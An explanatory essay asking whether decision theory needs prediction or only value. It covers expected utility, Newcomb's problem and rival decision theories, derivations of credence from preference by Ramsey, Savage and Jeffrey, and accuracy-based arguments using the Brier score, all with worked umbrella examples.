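# Does decision theory need prediction, or only value?

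## Where does prediction enter a theory of choice?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. In its standard form, expected utility theory, a choice depends on how much the agent wants each possible outcome and how likely she thinks it is. These likelihoods are forecasts, and theorists disagree about whether they are fundamental. Some hold that accurate forecasting is part of rationality itself. Others regard it as a means to the agent's ends, and think that a foundational theory could derive forecasts from preferences or do without them.

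Some vocabulary first. An *act* is something the agent can do, a *state* is a fact outside her control that affects the result, and an *outcome* is a result she cares about for its own sake. A *utility* is a number that measures how strongly she prefers an outcome; she may prefer generous outcomes to selfish ones, so utility need not mean money or pleasure. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. To find the expected utility of an act A, one takes each state s, multiplies the credence in it by the utility of what A would yield there, and adds up the products:

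EU(A) = Σ P(s) × U(A in s)

The agent should choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella.

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

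Taking the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If her credence in rain fell below 0.5, she should leave it at home. Her choice also depends on her utilities. Suppose her credence stays at 0.6, but her utilities are 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so she should leave it.

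### What the agent has to forecast

The 0.6 is a forecast of the state of the world. It applies to both rows of the table because the weather is the same whatever she packs. By evening she will know whether it rained, so we can grade her forecast. Predictive accuracy is how close credences are to the truth, and a scoring rule measures it.

She must also forecast what follows from each option. This forecast is easy to miss in the table, where an umbrella is certain to keep her dry. Suppose the day is windy and she thinks that, if it rains, the umbrella has an even chance of blowing inside out, which would leave her as badly off as having none. Taking it is then worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3.5, less than the 4 for leaving it, even though her probability of rain has not changed.

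Predictions about options matter most when the choice changes the probabilities of the outcomes. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam or have a good time instead. She values passing without studying at 5, passing after studying at 1, failing without studying at −2 and failing after studying at −8. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not, so studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. If she had used the same credence in passing for both options, however accurate, she would have wrongly chosen not to study, because she prefers not having studied whether she passes or fails.

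The student can check only one of her two conditional forecasts against what happens, because she will either study or not. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) go further and regard an agent's picture of what would happen under each option as a tool she constructs from her beliefs, not as a belief itself. *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper in which they take this view, proposes that an agent should choose as if settling the output of the mathematical function she computes.

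Finally, the chooser may predict her own choice. Predicting a future choice is ordinary prudence. For example, a walker who always leaves umbrellas on trains should count the price of a new one as a reason against taking hers. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, describes someone who would like to go to a bar and stay sober, but knows that once there he will prefer to drink. A "sophisticated" chooser takes this into account and stays away.

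Forecasting the choice one is making right now is stranger. On one standard definition, the credence in an outcome given an act is the credence in the act and the outcome together, divided by the credence in the act. Say the walker is 70% sure that she will take the umbrella. Her credence in leaving it and getting wet is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and dividing by 0.3 gives back the 0.6 she started with. The forecast of her own act cancels out, but the definition still requires her to have a nonzero credence in each act. If she is certain that she will take the umbrella, the ratio for leaving it is 0/0, which is undefined. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object that a deliberating agent should have no such *act credences* at all. A related idea, inherited from Kant, is that predicting and deciding belong to separate standpoints. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) challenges this idea.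 The familiar awkward case is Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he will not write a review he has strong reason to write, but the paper turns to happier cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do.

### Newcomb's problem

These forecasts appear together in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would one-box. The predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent knows all of this.

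| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose we treat each choice as evidence and measure utility in dollars. If the agent learned that she was about to take one box, she would be 99% confident that the opaque box held a million dollars. If she learned that she was about to take both, she would be 99% confident that it was empty.

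- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor could be much less accurate than this. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected value as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

*Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on the agent's performing them. In effect, the agent chooses the act that would be the best news, so she takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

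*Causal decision theory* ranks acts by what they would bring about. The predictor has already acted, so the agent cannot change what is in the opaque box, and she should use the same credence x that it is full for both acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000x and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000, so she takes both boxes whatever x is.

*Updateless decision theory* ranks *policies*, which are rules that assign an action to every possible observation. The agent picks the best policy according to her prior, the credences she had before observing anything, and does not revise the ranking afterwards. In Newcomb's problem, her prior implies that the box is likely to be full if her policy is to one-box, so she takes only that box.

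Updateless decision theory grew out of Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In normal problems, it leads to the same policy as updating one's beliefs and then choosing, as Yudkowsky points out in *Updateless decision theories* (2016). An updateless agent still forecasts its own behaviour, and according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, these probabilities are an important input to its calculation.

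Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without reaching consensus. One-boxers point out that nearly all of them leave with a million. Two-boxers reply with a thought experiment, set out by Schwarz, in which a friend who wants you to do well has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise you to take both boxes, and it seems perverse to act against advice you already know a better-informed friend would give. Two-boxers compare the winners to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, but not because of where they sit.

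The camps disagree about how to forecast what follows from an act. They can agree about the payoffs, the predictor's record and even the probability that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to how an agent represents the world and how she uses that representation to construct a hypothetical for each option. A causal theorist's hypothetical preserves only the correlations that run from the act to its effects. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which reaches the same totals of $990,000 and $11,000, attributes the causal theorist's poor results to this representation, in which her act has no source and so nothing connects it to the prediction. The disagreement remains even when the predictor is certain to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists still recommend both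 boxes in that case, because the agent would have done better by $1,000 by taking both.

### Is forecasting basic, or a tool?

On one view, accurate prediction is a basic part of rational agency. A walker might carry an umbrella under a clear sky because she is sure, against every forecast, that it will pour. Her act fits her beliefs and wishes, but she has still gone wrong, and the fault is in her prediction rather than her preferences. Proponents of this view can grant that good forecasts are useful, but they hold that a bad one is a failure of reason even when it does no harm.

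Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, describes a way of building the theory that suits this view. It begins with the philosopher James Joyce's argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because closeness to the truth requires it. The argument makes no appeal to practical benefit. One applies the resulting probabilities to decisions only afterwards. The order matters because Joyce's argument by itself does not connect degrees of belief to action.

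On the opposing view, value or preference is basic, and a forecast is justified by how it serves the agent's ends. In a *value-directed formalism*, the basic terms are preferences, values or estimates of value, and the theorist derives forecasts from them or leaves forecasts out. In Dai's example, a program draws balls one at a time from an urn of five red and five white. Before each draw the agent must name a probability of red, and all it wants is a high score under a logarithmic scoring rule. It does best by naming the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Dai's design has no explicit step for revising beliefs, but the agent gives the same answers as Bayesian updating would. It is less clear how much this proves, because the agent works out its answers by studying a program that already lists all ten balls, and so contains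 an accurate description of the urn from the start.

Later in 2009, in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai raised the more radical possibility that dividing preferences into beliefs and values is an accident of human evolution, which other rational minds may not share. He did not claim that this was true or even likely, and he contrasted it with his view of anticipation, about which he was evidently more confident. If it were true, people's inability to imagine choosing without forecasts would be poor evidence about agents in general.

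### What it would mean to replace prediction

A claim that value can replace prediction may be about the theory's axioms, the agent's internal workings, or the standard for judging the agent. Removing prediction from one of these does not remove it from the others.

Prediction is easiest to remove from the axioms. In standard decision theory, as Easwaran notes, rational preference is the primitive notion, and theorists construct both probability and utility from it. They rely on a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. A walker who acts as though rain were 60% likely still acts that way, but the theorist no longer lists that number among the assumptions. The theorem does not guarantee that 0.6 is the degree to which she actually believes it will rain.

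Saying that an agent works without prediction is a claim about its mechanism. A walker with no opinions about the weather might take her umbrella whenever the barometer reads below a pencil mark on the wall. If whoever drew the mark chose it well, she will do as well as someone who turns the same reading into a probability. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives the formal counterpart, an algorithm that calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, and keeps the best one. When an input does arrive, the algorithm only has to look up its answer, because it did all its forecasting in the earlier calculation.

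It can also be hard to say whether a given mechanism contains forecasts. In the comments under Dai's post on beliefs and values, one reader discussed a dog that learns not to bark because someone pokes it with a hot poker. He saw no separate belief and value there, only weaker connections to the neurons that trigger barking. Another reader replied that nobody expects to find a utility function by dissecting an animal, and that such a model is meant to match the behaviour and make sense of it. The first reader was describing the mechanism and the second a model of the behaviour, so the best model could include predictions even if the wiring contains none.

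The last place prediction could enter is the standard for judging decision theories. Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories by the utility that agents who follow them achieve. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, identifies the premise behind this: whether a pattern of behaviour is rational depends on how good it is for the agent. By that measure, accurate credences don't count in themselves, and a walker with absurd ideas about clouds is not irrational if she reliably ends up dry and unburdened. Causal theorists reject the measure, at least for Newcomb's problem, which they say rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays for the predicted choice, however the agent arrives at it, and that any agent is free to make that choice. But by utility achieved they mean the utility one would *expect* an agent to attain, on average, over repeated encounters with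 the problem. So even if an agent can count as rational without making a forecast, judging how well she does requires one.

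## Can probabilities be derived from preferences?

Deriving probabilities and utilities from preferences is difficult because a single preference depends on both. Someone who prefers to take an umbrella may think rain is likely, or may think it unlikely but hate getting wet.

### Ramsey's method

In 1926, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched a way to separate an agent's probabilities from their values. His method uses preferences between what *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls conditional prospects, such as "a concert ticket if it rains, a coffee if it doesn't". Ramsey first looks for an *ethically neutral* proposition, one whose truth or falsity doesn't matter to the agent in itself. A natural candidate is that a tossed coin will land heads.

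Call the proposition p, and suppose the walker prefers the ticket to the coffee. Offer her "ticket if p, coffee if not" or "coffee if p, ticket if not". If she is indifferent, her credence x in p satisfies

x·u(ticket) + (1 − x)·u(coffee) = x·u(coffee) + (1 − x)·u(ticket)

which simplifies to (2x − 1)(u(ticket) − u(coffee)) = 0. She does not value the prizes equally, so x must be 1/2.

We can then use a proposition p with credence 1/2 to measure utility. If she is indifferent between "A if p, D if not" and "B if p, C if not", then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D. Comparing enough gaps yields a scale on which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Suppose the coffee is at 0 on this scale, a book at 6 and the ticket at 10.

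If she is indifferent between the book for certain and "ticket if it rains, coffee if not", then 6 = 10 × P(rain), so her credence in rain is 0.6. This works like betting odds, with utilities in place of money, since she would give up a sure 6 for a chance of 4 more. The prizes must be worth the same to her in any weather, so an umbrella would not work as a prize because it is worth more to her in the rain.

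Every equation here assumes that she ranks prospects by expected utility. The derivation also assumes that her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out. Ramsey therefore derives the numbers but assumes the rule that connects them to preference. He later replaced his psychological reading of the numbers, in the 1929 postscript *Probability and Partial Belief*, with a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. Philosophers have also questioned ethical neutrality, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a new theorem in response.

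### Savage's acts and states

The statistician Leonard Savage published a much more influential theory in 1954. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, he begins with a set of states and a set of outcomes, and treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Leaving the umbrella is the function that assigns "wet" to rain and "dry, free" to no rain. The agent must have preferences over all such functions, including some that nobody could perform, such as one that leaves her wet from the rain whether or not it rains.

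Savage defines comparative belief in terms of preference. The agent considers one event (a set of states) more likely than another if she would rather stake a good prize on it. His axioms ensure that these comparisons behave like comparisons of probability. For example, her preferences must be complete and transitive, the size of the prize must not affect which event she would rather bet on, and she must rank outcomes the same way in every state. The states must also be finely divisible, which one can arrange by adding the results of enough coin tosses to their descriptions.

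Under the best-known axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, a person comparing two acts should ignore the states in which both acts have the same outcome. The economist Maurice Allais devised a case in which many people violate it. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
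| Option 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Option 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Option 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer option 2 to option 1, and option 3 to option 4. But options 1 and 2 have the same outcome in the last column, as do options 3 and 4, and without that column the two choices are identical. If the outcomes are just sums of money, no probabilities and utilities fit both preferences. A defender of the axiom can redescribe the outcomes so that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than just getting nothing.

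Savage proved that if an agent satisfies all six axioms, her ranking of acts matches their expected utilities under exactly one probability function over the states and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. He derived the expected utility rule from the axioms, whereas Ramsey had assumed it.

However, the derivation requires a prior judgement about what depends on the agent's acts. The sure-thing principle is only reasonable if those acts do not affect how probable the states are. Consider a smoker deciding whether to quit. The theorist cannot divide the states by how long she will live, because her choice affects that. Savage needs other states, such as how her body is disposed to react to smoke. To select them, the theorist must already know which facts she believes are independent of her choice.

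### Jeffrey's single ranking

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the need for such states by giving up the division between acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, "it rains", "I take the umbrella" and "I get wet" are all propositions, and the agent ranks them together by how desirable she would find their truth. An act is simply a proposition that she can make true. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the ways p₁, p₂, … in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given p:

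Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Since these probabilities are conditional on the act, the smoker can describe her problem in terms of lifespan, just as she sees it.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. The theorem requires a complete, transitive and continuous ranking over propositions that one can always divide into finer ones. It also requires *averaging*, which means that if p and q are incompatible, "p or q" must rank between them, or level with both if they are equally desirable.

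Bolker's remaining axiom, *impartiality*, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose p and q are incompatible and equally desirable, and r is better than both and incompatible with each. If the agent is indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r", she must think p and q equally probable. If she thought p less probable, r would be more likely given "p or r" than given "q or r", and she would prefer "p or r". Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever r we use. Jeffrey admitted that the axiom lacked independent appeal and was "there because we need it".

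From these assumptions Bolker derives a probability function and a desirability function, but many other pairs fit the same ranking.

### One set of choices, several forecasts

Savage's result does yield a single probability function, but its uniqueness depends on an assumption that preferences cannot support. The umbrella table from the previous section used a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. If we change these to 0.3 and 0.7, multiply every utility in rain by 2, and every utility in dry weather by 4/7, each act's expected utility stays the same.

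| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original credences | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| New credences | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Take umbrella | 10 | 20/7 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 40/7 | 4 |

The totals are the same as before, and they would be for any other act. An outcome with utility u in rain used to contribute 0.6u and now contributes 0.3 × 2u = 0.6u. In dry weather, it used to contribute 0.4u and now contributes 0.7 × (4/7)u = 0.4u. We therefore can't learn from the walker's choices between acts, even elaborate bets, whether the walker thinks rain is more likely than not.

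The assumption of *state-independent utility*, which says that an outcome has the same utility in every state, rules out the second description. Being dry and encumbered is worth 5 in any weather under the first description, but 10 in rain and about 2.9 otherwise under the second. If we require the utility to be the same in all weather, the only possible credence is 0.6. But the walker's preferences give us no evidence for this requirement. Savage's axiom requires only that she *rank* outcomes the same way in every state, and multiplying their utilities by 2 or 4/7 does not change the ranking. Because the two descriptions agree about all of her preferences, no axiom about those preferences could distinguish between them.

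Making the outcomes more specific raises other problems. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is a different experience from carrying one in sunshine, so perhaps these should count as separate outcomes. Each would then occur in only one state, so there would be no utilities to compare under the requirement of equal utility across states. Savage's theory would also require preferences over absurd acts, such as one that results in carrying an umbrella in sunshine when it is raining.

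In a 1990 paper on state-dependent utilities, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the derived probability is unique only relative to a choice of which outcomes count as constant in value. They illustrated this with prizes in two currencies. In a simple version, a euro will soon be worth either one dollar (weak) or two (strong), and the agent's utility is proportional to her money. She is indifferent between winning $1 if the euro is weak and winning $1 if it is strong. If a dollar has constant value, her credence that the euro will be strong is 1/2. If a euro has constant value instead, that credence is 2/3, because a dollar buys a whole euro in the weak state but only half a euro in the strong one. Both descriptions fit all her bets, and each has state-independent utilities in its own currency.

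Citing earlier work, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) note in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent agents whose utilities depend on the state, and that people are arguably such agents. If the theorems also set the standard of rationality, everyone ought to have state-independent utilities, which is hard to believe. Since an agent's choices fix only the product of a possible world's weight and its utility, some theorists go further and interpret the weight as how much the agent cares about that world, rather than how likely she thinks it is.

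The freedom in Jeffrey's theory has a different form. If P and Des represent a ranking, then so do

P′(X) = P(X) × (c·Des(X) + d)

Des′(X) = (a·Des(X) + b) / (c·Des(X) + d)

as long as the constants a, b, c and d meet these conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which preserves the order of desirability;
- c·Des(X) + d > 0 for every proposition X in the ranking, which keeps its probability positive;
- c·Des(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

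The transformation works because, by Jeffrey's equation, probability times desirability is additive over incompatible propositions, just as probability is. A weighted sum of the two is therefore also additive.

Suppose that rain has probability 0.6 and desirability −2, and no rain has probability 0.4 and desirability 3, so that T has desirability 0. Set a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/4 and d = 1. The probability of rain becomes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and that of no rain becomes 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7, while their desirabilities become −4 and 12/7. The transformation is legitimate if nothing in the ranking originally had a desirability of −4 or below. It makes good news more probable and bad news less probable. Likewise, the more desirable the agent finds one of her own acts, the more the transformation raises her credence that she will perform it.

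Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a theorem that two probability functions on an infinite domain must be identical if they put all its propositions in the same order of probability. Any two distinct functions that fit a Jeffrey ranking must therefore order at least one pair of propositions differently, as happened with rain and no rain.

Uniqueness can be restored in at least three ways. If desirability has no upper or lower bound, any nonzero c would make some probability negative, so c must be 0 and P′ = P. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post, mentions this condition and a second one, taking judgements of comparative probability as primitive. James Joyce favours the second approach and thinks Jeffrey's theory is right not to extract a unique probability from preference. But this approach gives up on deriving belief from preference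 alone. Richard Bradley stays closer to that idea by having the agent also rank conditionals such as "if it rains, I will get wet".

### Are the derived numbers the agent's beliefs?

Even if we settle on one probability function, Meacham and Weisberg object that it need not describe anything in the agent. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires, but that does not make it human. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that he knows how, but he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities as before the blow, even though his credences have changed.

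The numbers also don't have to be probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns the walker's 0.6 into 0.5 and her 0.4 into −1/3. The new numbers rank events in the same order, and she will make the same choices if her decision rule converts them back to probabilities before weighing the outcomes. Savage's uniqueness result holds only if the numbers are probabilities and are combined by the expected utility rule.

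People do not choose as the theorem requires, which counts against the psychological claim that their credences are the ones it assigns. For example, many will cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. A defender could instead *define* credences as the numbers the theorem assigns. Then only people who satisfy the axioms have credences, and they already maximise expected utility, so there is no point in telling them to do so.

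Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, is more sympathetic to explaining credence by its role in choice, and suggests that theorems for less demanding decision theories might suit real people better. He objects that Savage's theorem leaves out too many beliefs, because it gives credences only to events, which are sets of states. In the walker's case, rain is an event, but "I take the umbrella" and "I get wet" are not, because the state of rain is compatible with her taking the umbrella or leaving it, and whether she gets wet in the rain depends on what she does. So the derivation gives her a credence in rain but none in getting wet, even though getting wet is what she is worried about.

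Dropping Savage's requirement that states be independent of acts would not close this gap. The gap appears whenever a state is compatible both with performing some act and with not performing it, and if every state settled which act the agent performed, she would have no decision to make. The gap undermines the argument that rational credences must obey the laws of probability, because someone could satisfy Savage's axioms and have coherent credences about the weather but incoherent ones about getting wet. One could extend the probability function to cover the missing propositions, but her preferences over acts would put no interesting constraint on the added values, and extensions that break the laws of probability would fit her preferences just as well.

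Those who reject credences about one's own acts, such as Spohn and Levi, can answer that nothing is missing. Elliott finds this implausible. Jeffrey's theory includes both acts and outcomes, but it treats a preference as a judgement about what would be desirable rather than a disposition to choose. Many theorists wanted to start from preference because choices can be observed. If preference is itself a hidden mental state, deriving belief from it does much less to explain belief in observable terms.

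### Changing what comes first

In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran starts from probability and utility and takes *dominance* as the most basic requirement on preference: an act that does better than another in every state is preferable to it. Dominance alone leaves most pairs of acts unranked, so the theory adds conditions under which the agent should be indifferent. Suppose there are ten equally likely states, and it rains in six of them. Leaving the umbrella has a utility of 0 in each rainy state and 10 in each of the other four. If the agent is indifferent to moving a unit of utility from one state to another that is equally likely, she can spread the 40 units evenly, which gives 4 in every state. Taking the umbrella gives 5 in every state, so it dominates this evened-out version of leaving it.

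In this example the agent has to know that the states are equally likely before she can compare the acts. The theory yields all the decisions of classical expected utility theory, and also yields decisions in some cases where expected utilities are infinite or undefined. Its assumptions are about as strong as the classical ones, though a theorist can weaken them slightly without proving a new representation theorem.

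Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, start from preferences but do not take states and outcomes as given. They observe that real choices do not come with a list of states. People choose between actions such as "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "leave the money in the bank", and they make some choices conditional on a test, as in "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, else buy Google". Blume and his co-authors therefore treat the objects of choice as short programs. The agent builds these from primitive choices and yes-or-no questions about the world, using "and", "not" and "if … then … else".

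They prove that if an agent's preferences between programs satisfy certain axioms, she can be represented as preferring programs with higher expected utility. The representation consists of a set of states, a set of outcomes, a function from states to outcomes for each program, a probability and a utility. The states and outcomes, like the probability and utility, are part of her own view of the problem. The theorem allows for programs she can't compare, but it may then yield a set of probabilities or utilities instead of a single one.

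Because programs are strings of symbols, the theory can also represent people whose choices depend on wording. In an experiment on treatments for lung cancer, 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery when told how many patients out of 100 survived, and 44% did when told the same results as numbers of deaths. On a standard account with fixed states, "68 alive after a year" and "32 dead after a year" are the same event. Blume and colleagues treat them as two tests, which an agent may not recognize as equivalent. A more sophisticated agent has a *theory*, a set of tests she takes to be true in every state, which can include their equivalence.

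*Language-based Decisions* (2021) develops the approach further. Its outcomes are themselves states, and its primitive programs all have the form do(φ), where φ is a formula in the agent's language, so the same language describes what she can test and what she can do.

The theorist still has to supply the language, including its primitive tests. One test that Blume and his co-authors mention, "the economy will be strong next year", is about the future. The theorem yields how likely the decision maker thinks a strong economy is, but it takes the test itself as given.

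### What follows for prediction

The claim that preference comes before probability is defensible as a claim about definition and measurement. A theorist can state exactly what pattern of choices would justify treating someone as 60% confident of rain, given rich enough preferences and a convention about utility.

The theorems do not show that those credences are accurate. The walker who is certain of a downpour under a clear sky can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, because they require only that her preferences be consistent with one another. Someone who thinks rationality includes accurate prediction can accept the whole derivation and add accuracy as a further requirement.

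The theorems also don't show that an agent could do without forecasting. In Savage's framework, an act's definition includes its consequence in each state. If the wind might wreck an umbrella, the theorist has to divide rain into states with and without a destructive gust. The uncertainty about what the umbrella will do remains, but as uncertainty about the state.

A person choosing in an unfamiliar situation also has to form a preference, usually by considering what would happen. Buchak reports Bermúdez's argument that if utility only measures preferences revealed in choice, the theory cannot explain what causes an agent's choices or restrict what she may choose in novel situations. A rule like the walker's pencil mark by the barometer can settle one choice without a forecast, but Savage's axioms require an agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. None of the theorems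 explains how she could form that ranking without predicting anything.

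## Is accuracy a goal in itself or a means to good decisions?

If a walker is wrong to be certain of a downpour under a clear sky, it is because her credence is far from the truth. Philosophers disagree about whether such inaccuracy is bad in itself or only because it leads to bad decisions.

### Accuracy dominance

Joyce argued in 1998 that closeness to the truth requires credences to obey the laws of probability. His argument needs a measure of inaccuracy, and the most popular one is the *Brier score*, where lower is better. To calculate it, we take the difference between the credence in each proposition and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), square it, and add up the squares.

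Suppose the walker has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. These credences are *incoherent*, meaning they break the laws of probability, which require credences in a proposition and its negation to add up to 1. We can compare her with someone who has a credence of 0.5 in each, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) does.

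| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The coherent credences score better whether or not it rains, so the walker can tell without looking outside that hers are less accurate than they could be. We can see why by plotting her credence in rain on one axis and her credence in no rain on the other. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between these points. Moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it shortens the distance to both ends. The Brier score is the square of that distance, so the move improves both scores. If her credences are already coherent, no change brings them closer to both ends.

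The result holds for any measure that is continuous and *strictly proper*. A measure is strictly proper if an agent with coherent credences expects them to score better than any alternative. Under such a measure, for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every state, but no set scores better than a coherent one in every state.

However, some natural measures are not strictly proper. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines drawing one ball at random from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by the absolute difference between credence and truth value, summed over the three colours. Whichever ball is drawn, a credence of 1/3 in each colour scores 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while a credence of 0 in each scores only 1, even though one of the three must be drawn.

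The accuracy theorist therefore has to exclude this measure without appealing to practical benefits. According to *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, Joyce insists that the conditions on accuracy measures do not depend on anyone's preferences or interests. In 2009 he argued that any coherent credences could be the only rational response to some body of evidence. If a measure is not strictly proper, someone with certain coherent credences will expect a different set to be at least as accurate, so she could rationally switch to it. But she could not rationally switch if her evidence permitted only the credences she has. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument. Richard Pettigrew defends it and has also tried to derive strictly proper measures from an idea of Ramsey's that links accuracy to calibration, which is how well an agent's probabilities match what happens. Levinstein doubts that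 the notion of closeness to the truth could rule out the plain difference by itself, because the plain difference is one of the most common measures of distance.

Even if the argument succeeds, it gives no grounds for criticising the walker who is certain of rain. Her credences of 1 and 0 are coherent, so no other credences score better both when it rains and when it doesn't. To criticise her, Pettigrew adds the principle that one should not adopt credences if some alternative has a better expected score under every objective chance function that might be the true one. If she knows that the chance of rain is 10%, her certainty has an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while credences of 0.1 and 0.9 have an expected score of only 0.18, and lower is better. But one still has to explain why credences should be judged by their expected scores under the chances.

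Dominance reasoning can even count against matching one's credences to known chances. In an example from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. She has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. On the Brier score, every set of credences that dominates hers has a credence in heads other than 0.7. She might reasonably object that following the argument would mean abandoning the one credence her evidence supports.

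Accuracy also doesn't determine which questions a person should have opinions about. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain has a total inaccuracy score of 0.5, which she could reduce to 0.25 by dropping one of the two opinions. Averaging the scores instead of adding them removes that advantage. But then she could get a perfect average by being certain that it will either rain or not and having no other opinions, which wouldn't help her decide whether to take an umbrella.

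### Scoring as betting

If accuracy matters because it improves decisions, we should be able to calculate how much an agent loses by having an inaccurate credence. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a proposition E is true and nothing otherwise, and its price c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An agent with credence p in E buys the ticket whenever c is below p. How much does she lose, on average, compared with someone who knows whether E is true?

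If E is true, the informed person buys at every price below 1 and gains 1 − c. The agent makes the same gain when the price is below p, but misses out when it is above p. Her average loss is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

If E is false, the informed person never buys. The agent pays c for a worthless ticket whenever c is below p, so her average loss is

∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2

The Brier score for this one credence is (1 − p)² if E is true and p² if it is false, which is twice the average loss in each case. With a credence of 0.7, for example, she loses an average of 0.045 if E is true and 0.245 if it is false, and the Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.49.

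The derivation also explains why the measure is strictly proper. An agent with a credence of 0.7 expects to lose 0.7 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.245 = 0.105. If she bet as though her credence were 0.9, she would also buy at prices between 0.7 and 0.9, which is more than she thinks the ticket is worth, and her expected loss would rise to 0.125. Betting as though her credence were lower would also raise her expected loss, because she would pass up tickets priced below what she thinks they are worth.

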